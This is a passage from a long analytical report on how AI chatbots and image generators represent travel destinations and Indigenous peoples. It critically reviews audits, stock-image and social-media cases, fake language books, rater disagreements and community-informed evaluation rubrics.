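| Uzbekistan | At most 7.9% | 15.3% | Heritage |
| Botswana | At most 7.9% | 36.1% | Wildlife |
| Kenya | At most 7.9% | 34.7% | Wildlife |

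Some of the change may come from the order of the questions. Both were asked in the same chat, so ChatGPT may have avoided countries it had just suggested, which would help explain why Japan fell and other countries rose. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT suggested Egypt for heritage and Kenya for wildlife. DeepSeek's lists are harder to use because the interests seem to have been mixed up somewhere in the data. Canada leads its heritage list, which also includes the Seychelles, and its wildlife list includes Greece, Italy and Spain.

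The general figures can also overstate how often ChatGPT recommends a country to outsiders. India was in 50 of ChatGPT's 216 general lists, but about half of those mentions seem to come from the lists for the 27 Indian travellers, nearly all of whom ChatGPT advised to travel within India.

In a more recent audit, the master's thesis *Understanding How AI Chatbots Act as Gatekeepers When Recommending Destinations*, Carmack (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 15 prompts three times each. High-income countries made up 88.9 per cent of the recommended destinations, led by Japan, New Zealand, Italy, Portugal and Iceland. All five are among the eight countries that ChatGPT recommended most often in Andreev and colleagues' general lists. A count of countries doesn't show whether New Zealand's high ranking benefits Māori tourism businesses or sends visitors to film locations and ski slopes instead.

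### What would count as a fair list

None of this shows how often a model should recommend Kenya or Samoa. Travellers differ in budget, distance from home and taste, so recommending all 22 regions equally often would be a strange standard.

One way to judge AI travel recommendations is to compare them with visitor numbers. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put 207 questions about weekend trips to three models in March 2025. Nine of the ten cities that GPT-4o recommended most were in the United States, as were all ten of Gemini's. Eight of the ten cities that international travellers visit most are in Asia, and the other two are in Europe.

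That comparison is a poor one for weekend trips, because a family driving from Atlanta to Asheville doesn't count as international travellers. But the researchers asked from Sweden, which makes a list of American cities look less sensible. Recommendations also differed between models. DeepSeek recommended Paris most often, and on average it recommended European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones. A place missing from one chatbot's lists may therefore appear in another's.

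Matching AI coverage of places to their visitor numbers would preserve the effects of earlier marketing. A place that few people visit because nobody mentions it would still go unmentioned.

### Absent from general advice, present as "authentic"

AI travel advice also tends to leave out smaller places. For *ChatGPT and the tourist trail*, Mellors (2025) held 50 conversations with ChatGPT, each with about 20 to 25 prompts, on world travel, sustainable travel and avoiding crowds. Broad questions mostly brought up Paris, Rome and New York, while phrases such as "off the beaten path" brought up Tbilisi, Medellín and Porto. ChatGPT rarely suggested villages or lesser-known islands, and it tended to describe them as tranquil, authentic or remote. It usually mentioned community-based tourism, which residents own or run, only when asked. For a sustainable trip to the Mediterranean, it often suggested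 Santorini or Dubrovnik, both already known for having too many visitors.

Mellors gives no counts, so "rarely" could mean one conversation in ten or one in fifty. He acknowledges that all his prompts were leading in some way. One "hidden gem" he reports, the Thai village of Pai, has been popular with backpackers for years, so even the unusual suggestions may already be common recommendations.

Together, these studies suggest how omission and exoticism reinforce each other. A community left out of most ordinary answers still appears when people ask for something ancient, spiritual or unspoiled, and those answers naturally dwell on those qualities. ChatGPT's figures for Egypt roughly indicate the size of the effect. Egypt was in 26 heritage lists and at most 17 general ones, so heritage requests produced at least 60 per cent of its mentions in these two sets, although there were three times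 as many general lists. Even if everything ChatGPT said about the pyramids were true, readers would seldom see Egypt mentioned in any other connection.

A model should include Varanasi in advice about spiritual journeys, because the city is sacred to Hindus. Answers to other requests are better evidence of a problem. Dakar hosts a well-known biennial of contemporary African art, but no West African city appeared in any of the answers Qadri and colleagues collected, including the 40 for people who like art. If a model also recommended Varanasi for its music and university, the answers about spirituality would do much less to define the city.

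The filter may also change how communities describe themselves. Suppose the guesthouse owner in Ilvara notices that chatbots mention the village only when people ask for authentic places. She has a reason to put "authentic" on her website and take down the photograph of the bus stop. Her site would then give future models one more source for the exotic version, written by an insider. None of these audits followed such a loop over time, so this is a prediction.

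People in some villages would prefer their village to be left out of AI travel advice, especially if they have seen how crowded Santorini has become with tourists, so omission isn't always a loss. An audit that counts how often a model mentions a community doesn't measure how often the community wants to be mentioned.

### When the traveller names the place

A traveller can get past omission by naming a destination. Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi tested what happens then, with about 100,000 travel requests to five models of 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They drew up to 25 places per country from a database of towns and villages with more than 1,000 people. (Ilvara would have been too small.)

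To measure how distinctive the advice was, the researchers adapted a standard score that gives a word more weight if few other places' answers use it. In the usual version, the weight is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of places and *n* is the number whose answers contain the word. With 100 places, "dosa" would get a weight of ln 50, or about 3.9, if it appeared in the answers for two of them, while "market" would get about 0.1 if it appeared in the answers for 90.

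Advice about sub-Saharan Africa was 37 to 43 per cent less distinctive than advice about North America, depending on the model, so an itinerary for a Malawian town was more likely to consist of a market, a museum and some local food. Distinctiveness correlated more strongly with how often a country's name appears in a large public collection of training text (0.45 to 0.53) than with its income per head (0.27 to 0.39). Answers about India were consistently among the most distinctive, which also suggests that wealth matters less than how much people have written about a place.

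The score doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, so an invented temple with an unusual name would raise it. Place-specific words such as "sphinx" and "pharaonic" would also make the advice look richer, though Urman and colleagues counted them as signs of flattening. A family in Cairo looking for a playground could get an answer that does well on this score and badly on theirs. Advice can fail by being generic or by being exotic, and neither score separates specific, useful detail from local cliché.

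Andreev and colleagues counted clichés in travel recommendations from ChatGPT and DeepSeek, using a list of 150 terms such as "hidden gem". ChatGPT averaged 0.86 clichés per recommendation and DeepSeek 0.89. ChatGPT used "paradise" most often, and "friendly locals" was also in its top ten. The paper concludes that almost every recommendation contains a cliché, but an average near one doesn't show that, since some could contain three and others none. The paper also doesn't compare destinations, so Germany may get as many clichés as Morocco.

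### Indigenous-run businesses

There seems to be no published audit of how often chatbots recommend Indigenous-run tourism businesses. This is a serious gap, because such an audit would measure which peoples the advice includes, and who earns from it, much more directly than a count of cities does.

*Invisible to the Machine* (2026) compares AI recommendations of restaurants, cafés and bars with a complete census of the market, using open questions instead of giving the model a list to choose from. A similar audit could test whether AI travel advice overlooks Indigenous-run tourism firms. It would list every tourism operator in a region, record which are Indigenous-run, and ask the model the questions ordinary visitors ask. It should also compare Indigenous-run firms with others that have about as many online reviews. If a gap in recommendations disappeared in that comparison, lack of publicity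 would be the likely cause, though the Indigenous-run firms would still be missing from the advice.

Such an audit could compare AI itineraries with Australian tourism figures. According to the Parliament of Australia's *First Nations tourism*, about 1.4 million visitors took part in an Indigenous tourism experience in 2019, including an estimated 17 per cent of international visitors. In Western Australia, 81 per cent of visitors were interested in Aboriginal tourism in 2018–19. An assistant that included an Indigenous experience in 17 per cent of its itineraries would match the participation rate of international visitors but fall far short of the level of interest among visitors to Western Australia.

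### Pictures of destinations

Without a standard, it is also hard to measure how similar pictures are. In one early test, researchers had the online generator DeepAI make ten pictures of each of ten large cities. Google's image-recognition software listed what was in each picture, and the program Doc2Vec turned each list into 20 numbers. The cosine similarity between pictures of the same city was about 0.99. The pictures showed London with red buses, Bangkok with temples and Sydney with the Opera House. The researchers concluded that generated images reinforce stereotypes of destinations.

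The 0.99 score is very weak evidence. Ten tourists' photographs of Paris would probably also show buildings, sky and the Eiffel Tower, and the test included no real photographs. It also needed a comparison between cities, because if Paris scores 0.99 against Bangkok too, the score doesn't reflect anything specific to either city. The score also looks too high for the labels. The most common ones for Paris, "building" and "sky", were each in only seven of the ten pictures, and "urban" and "window" were in five. For two lists of ten labels with five in common, a direct calculation gives 5/(√10 × √10), or 0.5. A method that scores such lists at 0.99 probably gives high scores to many pictures that differ. The red buses and temples are better evidence, but nobody counted how often tourists photograph them.

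*Visual Divide in Tourism* (2026), in the *Journal of Travel Research*, compares AI-generated pictures of destinations with photographs. The researchers collected 18,647 photographs of London, Bali, Dubai, Sicily and Paris posted on Flickr in 2024, and generated 20,000 pictures of the same places with four models, including Imagen 4 and DALL-E 3. Of 91 measured features, 84 differed significantly between the two sets. Even trivial differences can be statistically significant in samples this large, so the spread of the pictures is more informative. On a combined measure of technical quality, the middle half of the generated pictures spanned a range of 0.54, compared with 1.19 for the middle half of the photographs.

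This sameness is in texture, noise and sharpness, where the study found the largest difference between the sets. Four programs would be unlikely to match the variety of thousands of cameras in all kinds of weather. The generated pictures also came from a single prompt, "Assuming you are traveling in xx, draw a photo of your trip", with the destination filled in, whereas Flickr users had many reasons for taking a photograph. Pictures of five famous destinations also can't show how generators depict peoples that outsiders seldom photograph.

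The researchers also showed people sets of four pictures, either all generated or all photographed, and obtained 136 usable questionnaires. Viewers rated the pictures in the generated sets as more alike, at 5.32 on a seven-point scale against 4.65 for the photographs. The more alike people found the pictures, the less authentic and creative they tended to find them, and lower ratings on those two qualities went with less desire to travel. Sameness was only weakly linked to each quality, at about −0.19 on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. These links also rest on viewers' own ratings, so someone who disliked a set may have rated it lower on everything.

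For the experiment, the researchers matched the two sets of pictures for places and scenes so that they would differ mainly in technical quality. Viewers were therefore reacting to how the pictures looked, and the study doesn't show whether they would notice that every picture of Bali had a temple in it. Adding camera noise and uneven light might well make the pictures seem more authentic without changing what they show.

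## Why outside readers do not catch the errors

A generated picture can look like a photograph and still be wrong about the people in it. Someone who knows those people could reject it at several points between the prompt and the reader. In one Australian case, nobody seems to have rejected the pictures until they were on sale.

### The Adobe Stock pictures

Adobe Stock is an online library where customers license pictures that contributors upload. *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* (Guenzler, 2025) reported that the site offered numerous AI-generated pictures labelled as showing Indigenous Australians. The children in one picture looked South-East Asian, and a man in another wore a headband with a Native American-style design. Several people had random markings on their faces and bodies.

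Errors in body markings are probably the hardest of these for an outsider to see, because someone who knows none of the designs can't tell a real one from an invented one. Okely explains in *The problem with AI generated images*, a comment for the Arts Law Centre of Australia, that each language group has its own markings, which can hold sacred knowledge, and that strict rules govern their design and use. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, according to McMullan and Stasiuk's *How AI images are ‘flattening’ Indigenous cultures* (2025).

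| Stage | Who could have stopped the picture | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The contributor, by naming a people and asking its members about the markings | Guenzler attributes the headband to a broad prompt |
| Upload | The contributor, by discarding the result | The contributor offered it for sale |
| Acceptance | Adobe's reviewers | Adobe accepted it |
| Listing | Adobe's staff, when they audited the collection | Descriptions still included "Aborigine", an outdated and offensive word |
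| Licensing | A customer's picture editor | Nothing about who bought it |
| Publication | Readers | Nothing about who saw it |

The last two rows matter for judging the harm. Guenzler showed that the pictures were on sale, but not that a school or travel company used one or that one misled anybody. The objections he collected also concern different things. Kylie Hill, a Wanyi and Kalkadoon artist, complained that the generated artworks take money from real artists, which would be true even if every design were correct.

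Adobe replied that library content not marked as editorial reflects its contributors' vision and "should not be interpreted as factual". That is reasonable for pictures of imaginary things, but a teacher who searches for "Indigenous Australians" wants to show a class what some Australians look like, and the pupils will never see Adobe's statement.

Rules don't help much if nobody who applies them can recognise a violation. Crikey, an Australian news site, found AI-generated "Indigenous art" on both Adobe's and Shutterstock's sites, although such marketplaces often have policies meant to protect Indigenous culture. Crikey had earlier reported, in a story about fake pictures of the Israel–Hamas war, that Adobe required contributors to disclose the use of AI and otherwise follow the same rules as for any other picture, such as the ban on illegal or infringing content. A reviewer could have followed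 those rules exactly and still accepted the headband.

### A presenter who doesn't exist

Community members can still correct a portrayal after publication, but whoever runs the page can delete their corrections. In December 2025, videos began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok of "Jarren", an AI-generated character who appears to be an Aboriginal man and talks about Australian animals. Guenzler (2026) reported in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* that the pages, called Bush Legend, belong to Keagan Mason, a South African living in New Zealand. They had 92,000 followers on Facebook, 89,000 on Instagram and 25,000 on TikTok, according to Te Ao Māori News' *No mob, no country* (2026).

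Many followers seemed to think Jarren was real, and according to Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*, some commented that he needed his own television show. The pages described the videos as "digitally created for education & awareness", which a casual viewer could take to mean edited on a computer. Guenzler confirmed that filters automatically deleted comments saying the videos were made by AI, so an insider could spot the problem immediately and comment on it without other viewers seeing the warning.

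A fact-checker might have passed the videos, because what Jarren says about the animals may well be true even though Jarren himself is fake. In Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind ‘digital blackface’ controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), the Māori AI specialist Peter-Lucas Jones argued that a few facts don't make a pretence authentic.

### A dictionary for people who can't check it

Language learners are especially easy to mislead because they don't yet know the language well enough to check what a book teaches them. In autumn 2024, Amazon was selling a series of books on the most common words in Plains Cree, Ojibwe and other Indigenous languages. Kevin Lewis, a Cree instructor, skimmed a sample for APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* and sensed within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or made up. The journalists found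 no trace of the supposed author, Thomas Bear.

Arppe (2024), in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, checked sample entries and found that five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns were entirely wrong. For example, the book translated *amisk*, which means "beaver", as "time". Arppe is a linguist who works on Cree, so scholarly knowledge can also be enough to catch such errors.

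Even a knowledgeable reader has to see the text to catch its errors. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates Ojibwe language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book before she discovered how bad it was. In *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she told Becking that it probably looks like a great resource at first glance.

AI probably wrote the books, but this isn't certain. Three AI detectors flagged the introduction to the Cree book, though such tools make mistakes. Arppe also got similar nonsense when he asked ChatGPT for common Cree words. Amazon removed the Cree book and several others after APTN contacted the company, but similar titles stayed on sale and the Ojibwe series came back under new listings.

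### Three errors and two readers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference knowledge can make. Suppose a text about Ilvara contains three errors. A villager spots each with a probability of 0.8 and an outsider with a probability of 0.1, and spotting one doesn't affect the chance of spotting another. The chance of spotting at least one is

villager: 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, or 99.2 per cent;

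outsider: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1 per cent.

It would take sixteen outsiders, each reading separately, to match one villager. The gap is much larger for finding all three errors. The villager has a 51.2 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single outsider.

Outside readers probably catch fewer errors than their number suggests, because their mistakes aren't independent. If they have all seen the same brochures, they will tend to miss the same errors, so adding more readers helps little. For example, a thousand of them could miss an inaccurate costume if it matches what they all expect.

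The figure for insiders also depends on which insider is reading, so a publisher who consults one may choose someone who can't spot the error. A Noongar woman from south-western Australia may know that a design isn't Noongar without knowing whether it belongs to a people 2,000 kilometres to the north. In *Back to the Communities*, some pictures presented Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss, and the only Swiss German in the Swiss group consistently gave them lower marks than the other members did.

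### Insider and outsider raters compared

Few studies directly compare how insiders and outsiders judge the same generated pictures. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) is the largest, with more than 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and South-East Asia. In one task, a rater from each region looked at a picture of a bag, car, cooking pot, dog, plate of food or shopfront, and marked the regions it could come from. Some pictures were real photographs and others came from two image generators.

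Raters were more likely than outsiders to recognise real photographs from their own region as representative of it. Outsiders often passed over pictures with no obvious local features, such as a plain bag, but more readily accepted generated stereotypes, including rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa and meat and potatoes for Europe. Outsiders can therefore also reject accurate pictures, which the calculation leaves out.

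The study has limits. It treats Africa as one region, so a Kenyan counts as an insider on Senegal, and the models it tested are several generations old. Across the generated pictures as a whole, the difference between insiders and outsiders was mixed. The evidence that outsiders accept stereotypes comes from examples and a small survey rather than a measured rate. Still, that evidence is consistent with what workshop participants predicted in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) and with interviews in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), which found that people with personal ties to a group were often more sensitive to stereotypes of it.

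In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese raters assess 626 pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image. The two groups agreed on which culture a picture showed, but their ratings on evaluative questions about the same pictures had a correlation of −0.12, so one group's ratings were almost useless for predicting the other's. The researchers deliberately included many pictures that would divide the groups, so this figure doesn't show how often people disagree in general. All ten raters also knew both cultures well, so they don't represent tourists well.

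### How votes can reward the stereotype

Disagreement between raters matters for training as well, because developers use people's votes to decide what a model should produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters choose between a familiar picture of a people and an accurate one. Outsiders make up 98 per cent of raters and prefer the familiar picture 60 to 40. The other 2 per cent are insiders, who prefer the accurate one 90 to 10. The familiar picture's share of the vote is

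0.98 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.59.

It wins with 59 per cent, and the insiders' strong preference moved the result by only one point. Insiders would need to make up 20 per cent of the raters to produce a tie.

Training can then turn a modest majority into a near-certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 59 per cent majority corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. Developers usually balance the score against a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of training multiplies the original odds of the familiar picture by e^(0.36/β). A model that started at even odds would produce the familiar picture 59 per cent of the time with β = 1, but about 97 per cent with β = 0.1.

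The reward model may also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features of text, such as length, had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people.

No study seems to have followed insider and outsider votes through to a finished model to see how they affect its cultural accuracy. The closest is *From Preferences to Prejudice*, in which Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied the gender and ethnicity of people in generated videos. They found that two collections of human votes on pictures strongly favoured White people and that reward models trained on those votes amplified their social biases. When they tuned a video model with such reward models, it picked up biases from them and its portrayals became more stable from frame to frame. But other AI models labelled the people's gender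 and ethnicity, and nobody checked whether the clothes or customs were right.

Two of the invented numbers should also be replaced with measured ones. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that little is public about who rates the data for most reward models, so the 2 per cent could be too high or too low. The outsiders' 60 to 40 preference matters even more, because if they were indifferent, the accurate picture would narrowly win on the insiders' votes. Hall and colleagues saw some raters choose pictures for their stereotyped backgrounds, but raters also often preferred realistic ones.

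### What travellers trust

Travellers know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Exploring value co-creation and co-destruction between consumers & generative artificial intelligence*, Bui, Filimonau and Sezerel (2025) interviewed 18 experienced users in Britain and Turkey, then ran a larger quantitative study. People valued ChatGPT mainly for planning and saving time. They complained mainly of its limited knowledge and inaccurate answers, but still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. That may be a sensible judgement about the errors they notice. A traveller who finds a museum closed learns that the chatbot gave the wrong opening hours, but may watch a dance without ever learning that the chatbot explained it wrongly.

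Trust may also make people feel better informed than they are. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative Artificial Intelligence Transforms Destination Cultural Narratives*, interviewed 38 people and surveyed 733 tourists about AI accounts of a destination's culture. Tourists who trusted the AI more and were more attached to it were less likely to feel that they were in an "information cocoon", seeing only a narrow range of information. They also had stronger intentions towards the destination, such as visiting. The link between attachment and feeling less enclosed was stronger among people who were confident they could handle misinformation.

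Readers can feel that an AI's accounts are varied, and feel confident that they can spot misinformation, but be wrong about both. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether the accounts were accurate. Their survey also can't show which way the effect runs, since people who happen to get varied answers may come to trust the AI because of them.

Some experimental evidence suggests that readers are warier of AI where culture is involved. In *Generative AI or Human Creativity?* (2026), 300 people read a travel guide presented as the work of an AI or a human traveller. For Mount Tai, a Chinese heritage site, readers of the human guide were keener to visit (5.86 on a seven-point scale, against 5.18 for the AI guide). For Shanghai Disneyland, readers of the AI guide were keener (5.82 against 5.36). The human guides were also more personal and emotional, so readers may have reacted to the writing rather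 than its supposed author. The paper also reports a test statistic of 14.56 for the contrast between destinations, but its averages and spreads imply about 39 with 75 people in each group.

The same paper reports that people who knew more about AI found the AI guides more credible. If that holds up, teaching travellers about AI won't necessarily make them more suspicious of an AI guide's account of Mount Tai, and they would need to know about the mountain to notice the errors.

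### Whether stereotyped output changes beliefs

Experiments show that stereotyped AI output can affect how people judge strangers. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 782 people. Participants saw photographs of unfamiliar men and women and chose two character traits for each. They then did the same for new faces, with trait recommendations from a supposed AI or short descriptions by GPT-3.5. Stereotyped advice made their choices more stereotyped than before; for example, they chose more traits associated with women for the female faces. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias.

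Like outsiders, participants knew nothing else about the person. But they could see the advice when they answered, so the study measures how far people follow a suggestion, not what they believe later. It also used only young White faces and concerned only gender.

Pictures can also affect people's judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report that people's social judgements became more biased after they interacted with Stable Diffusion, which shows too many White men in powerful, well-paid jobs. Alvero and colleagues had 570 participants assess job applicants, and those who had seen AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to the real candidates who came next. A visitor who has seen many glamorous pictures of a festival might likewise find the real village disappointing, though nobody has tested this.

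None of these experiments used portrayals of an Indigenous people or an ethnic minority. They make it plausible that the second Ilvara text changes what readers believe about the village, but the size and duration of the effect are unknown.

### Guidebooks, searches and labels

Guidebooks also got things wrong, and nobody seems to have compared their error rates with those of chatbots for the same places, so AI may even be more accurate. But a printed guidebook usually has a publisher readers can contact, and every copy of an edition contains the same error, so one correction can fix the next edition. A chatbot may write a new text for each traveller, leaving no edition to correct. The fake language books sold on Amazon also lacked most of the safeguards of older printed books, because readers had no real author to contact.

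Looking up a picture online may not reveal that it is fake. *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* (Dirga, August 2025) examines a picture on Facebook that supposedly showed a huge rock painting of Wandjina, a creation spirit sacred to three peoples of the Kimberley region. Kirsty Burgu, a Ngarinyin Worrorra artist from the region, saw that the figure lacked the halo that represents clouds. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman added that such paintings typically occur inside rock shelters, not on exposed cliffs. A reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture, led only to social media posts that repeated the claim. Some posts presented the same picture as a discovery in India.

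Searching for genuine Wandjina art would have worked better, because galleries show real examples online. But a reader must first suspect the picture and then know which details to compare. Searches can also lead readers back to the stereotype. One of Hall and colleagues' raters used pictures from Google to decide whether a scene looked African.

Labels can warn readers that AI made the content, but they often disappear before readers see them. Adobe marks AI pictures on its own site, but Crikey found that Adobe's AI-generated war pictures had spread across the internet without the mark. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text, but according to The Decoder's *Amazon is still struggling to stem the flood of AI-generated fake books*, as of August 2025 it did not share those disclosures with customers. Meta's guidance may require a label for realistic video, but it doesn't require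 one for still images.

Labelling a text as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read arguments about four policy proposals. Although 94.6 per cent of those who saw an AI or human label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on how far the arguments changed their attitudes or on how accurate they thought the text was. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. More doubt isn't always an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites earlier work in which labels lowered trust in headlines even when the headlines were true.

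A label marking a picture as AI-generated shows how it was made, but not whether it is accurate. Suppose a library holds 100 generated pictures of a people, 40 of them with a serious mistake, and labels all 100. A reader who ignores the labels accepts the 40 flawed pictures, while one who rejects every labeled picture loses the other 60. Neither can use the label to tell the two groups apart, because it is the same on every picture. AI labels also don't flag errors in human work, such as a photograph of a model whom the photographer dressed in the wrong headdress.

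Bush Legend is an exception because its main falsehood is that Jarren is a real man. A clear label on every video would have corrected that, but viewers still wouldn't have known that his body paint was meaningless.

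## How people from the community judge the portrayals

In studies, people shown pictures of their own community notice factual mistakes, but they also talk about what is missing, whether anyone would behave that way, and what a stranger would conclude. Judging a portrayal by such meanings, as well as by whether its objects are correct, is called thick evaluation. The name goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that a thin description of a wink mentions only an eye closing, while a thick one explains whether the person is flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of someone else's wink.

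### What people judge besides accuracy

Rida Qadri, who also led the study of PaLM's city descriptions, and three Google colleagues held workshops with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India for *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. Participants first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented individually on the resulting pictures. They then met for about four hours to discuss them. The researchers left "good representation" undefined so that participants would define it themselves, and five dimensions emerged.

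| Dimension | What people judged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Whether a thing matches the real one | Models couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Whether expected things are absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches, post offices or railway stations |
| Specificity | Whether details fit the particular group | Saris looked north Indian instead of Marathi |
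| Coherence | Whether people, things and behaviour belong together | Women wore jewellery at a Press Club where women go to protest |
| Connotation | What the picture implies | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

Comparing an AI picture of the Lotus Tower with photographs is enough to check it, because there is only one Lotus Tower. The same check wouldn't catch what is wrong with the Press Club picture, because the women, the jewellery and the building might each be accurate. A villager could likewise mark down the second Ilvara text for missingness and connotation.

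People from the same community can disagree about whether pictures of it should look less like a brochure. One Sri Lankan participant missed the post offices, while another wanted to see the national bird and trees. A developer who added the bird and trees to every picture of Sri Lanka would be exoticizing the country, even though a Sri Lankan had asked to see them.

Participants also disagreed about how flattering a picture should be. Some Pakistanis wanted to keep the stray cats and electricity poles that an ambassador would probably leave out. One participant thought pictures of women should show traditional clothes because only a small minority dress otherwise, and another replied that at least one picture in four could show a modern woman. They disagreed about what the pictures were for, so exact figures on women's clothing wouldn't settle the question.

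Participants expected outsiders to be worse at judging the pictures, though no outsiders took part to test this. They reasoned that foreigners already have an idea of the country, so a picture that matches it looks accurate to them and they miss the stereotype. One Pakistani participant said that he had a biased view of Africa himself and would rate pictures of it accordingly. Insiders' knowledge is also hard to pass on. Participants who felt that a picture was wrong often couldn't explain why and said things like "there's a vibe", which is too vague to use in a guide for outside raters.

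### Huts, chalets and pints of Guinness

*Back to the Communities*, by a British-based team, began as a plan for a checklist of cultural elements. The team dropped the idea after workshops with 34 people, where specialists in cultural studies warned against any universal test. Instead, they formed small groups from Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda, each with a researcher from that country and about two other people. In 2025 they used Google's Gemini app to make three pictures for each of 13 prompts per country, 312 in total. The groups rated the pictures and then discussed them.

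Community members found stereotypes in nearly 75 per cent of the pictures and considered half of those demeaning. The Ugandan group judged 60 per cent of its pictures demeaning, and the Nigerian group only 3 per cent. The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but judged none demeaning.

The 75 per cent figure partly reflects the method. Four of the 13 prompts included the word "typical" or "traditional", and evaluators answered a question about whether there were any stereotypes and, if so, which ones, which encourages people to look for them.

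The Ugandan and Swiss participants both thought about tourists. The Ugandans objected that even pictures of Kampala, the capital, looked rural and poor, and one feared that they would put visitors off. The Swiss, by contrast, said that their stereotypes matched the idealised Switzerland that the country itself advertises. The researchers explain the difference partly by power, because the Swiss felt that their country had more say over its image. The stereotypes themselves may also matter, since a thatched hut suggests poverty in a way that a chalet doesn't, and so may the fact that most outsiders have also heard about Swiss banks and trains. The study can't separate these explanations.

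The Irish group laughed at the pictures of Irish families with a pint, but Irish people living abroad reacted more negatively than those at home, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced as emigrants. Power alone doesn't explain the negative reactions, since Ireland is a rich country whose own tourist trade sells Guinness. A stereotype may therefore do most harm when people have to deal with others who believe it. Someone in Zurich rarely meets a person who thinks less of her because of chalets, whereas a Ugandan who applies for a job in Europe may well meet someone who thinks that Uganda is all huts.

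If this is right, the same picture can be harmless to one member of a community and harmful to another. It would also explain why flattering portrayals can do harm, since an employer who admires a people's ancient songs may still not think of them as engineers. But a rating of "demeaning" doesn't show that anyone was treated worse. To test the role of power, researchers could show Swiss people a stereotype their country doesn't advertise, such as bankers hiding stolen money, and show Ugandans pictures their own tourist board chose. If control over the image matters most, Ugandans should mind those pictures less, even when they include huts.

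The 60 per cent figure also hides a lot of disagreement. The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. On whether pictures were demeaning, the Ugandan group's alpha was 0.09. Two people who each flagged 60 per cent of the pictures at random would disagree about 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 per cent of them. An alpha of 0.09 brings that down only to about 44 per cent. Either the Ugandan evaluators had different pictures in mind or some of them flagged far more than others. The Swiss evaluators agreed about every picture.

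### From workshops to a checklist

Developers can't hold a four-hour discussion in every community each time they release a model. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, looked for a way to collect people's knowledge once and then apply it automatically. They worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in Britain, 9 people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and 8 from neighbouring Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, participants discussed whether real and generated pictures of two objects from their own culture were fit to show the public, and why. (Blind participants heard descriptions of the pictures.)

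The researchers turned the answers into six rubrics with a total of 48 yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and a tip, and no curved handle or candy-cane stripes. Participants in all three communities cared whether the object would work and whether a viewer could mistake it for something else. Blind participants disliked canes that looked like walking sticks, which mostly sighted people use.

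A rubric that GPT-4o wrote without help from community members listed a visual display as a feature of a braille notetaker, a device for reading and writing by touch. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, was much closer to the community's. Members also had preferences that factual knowledge could not supply, so an accurate picture can still fail to meet their criteria. Many real notetakers have an ordinary typewriter-style keyboard, but blind participants wanted pictures to show a braille keyboard, partly because they campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

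To test the rubrics, a researcher and GPT-4o each applied them to 300 pictures from five image models, 50 per object. A picture had to meet every criterion to pass. The last column of the table shows the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
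| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

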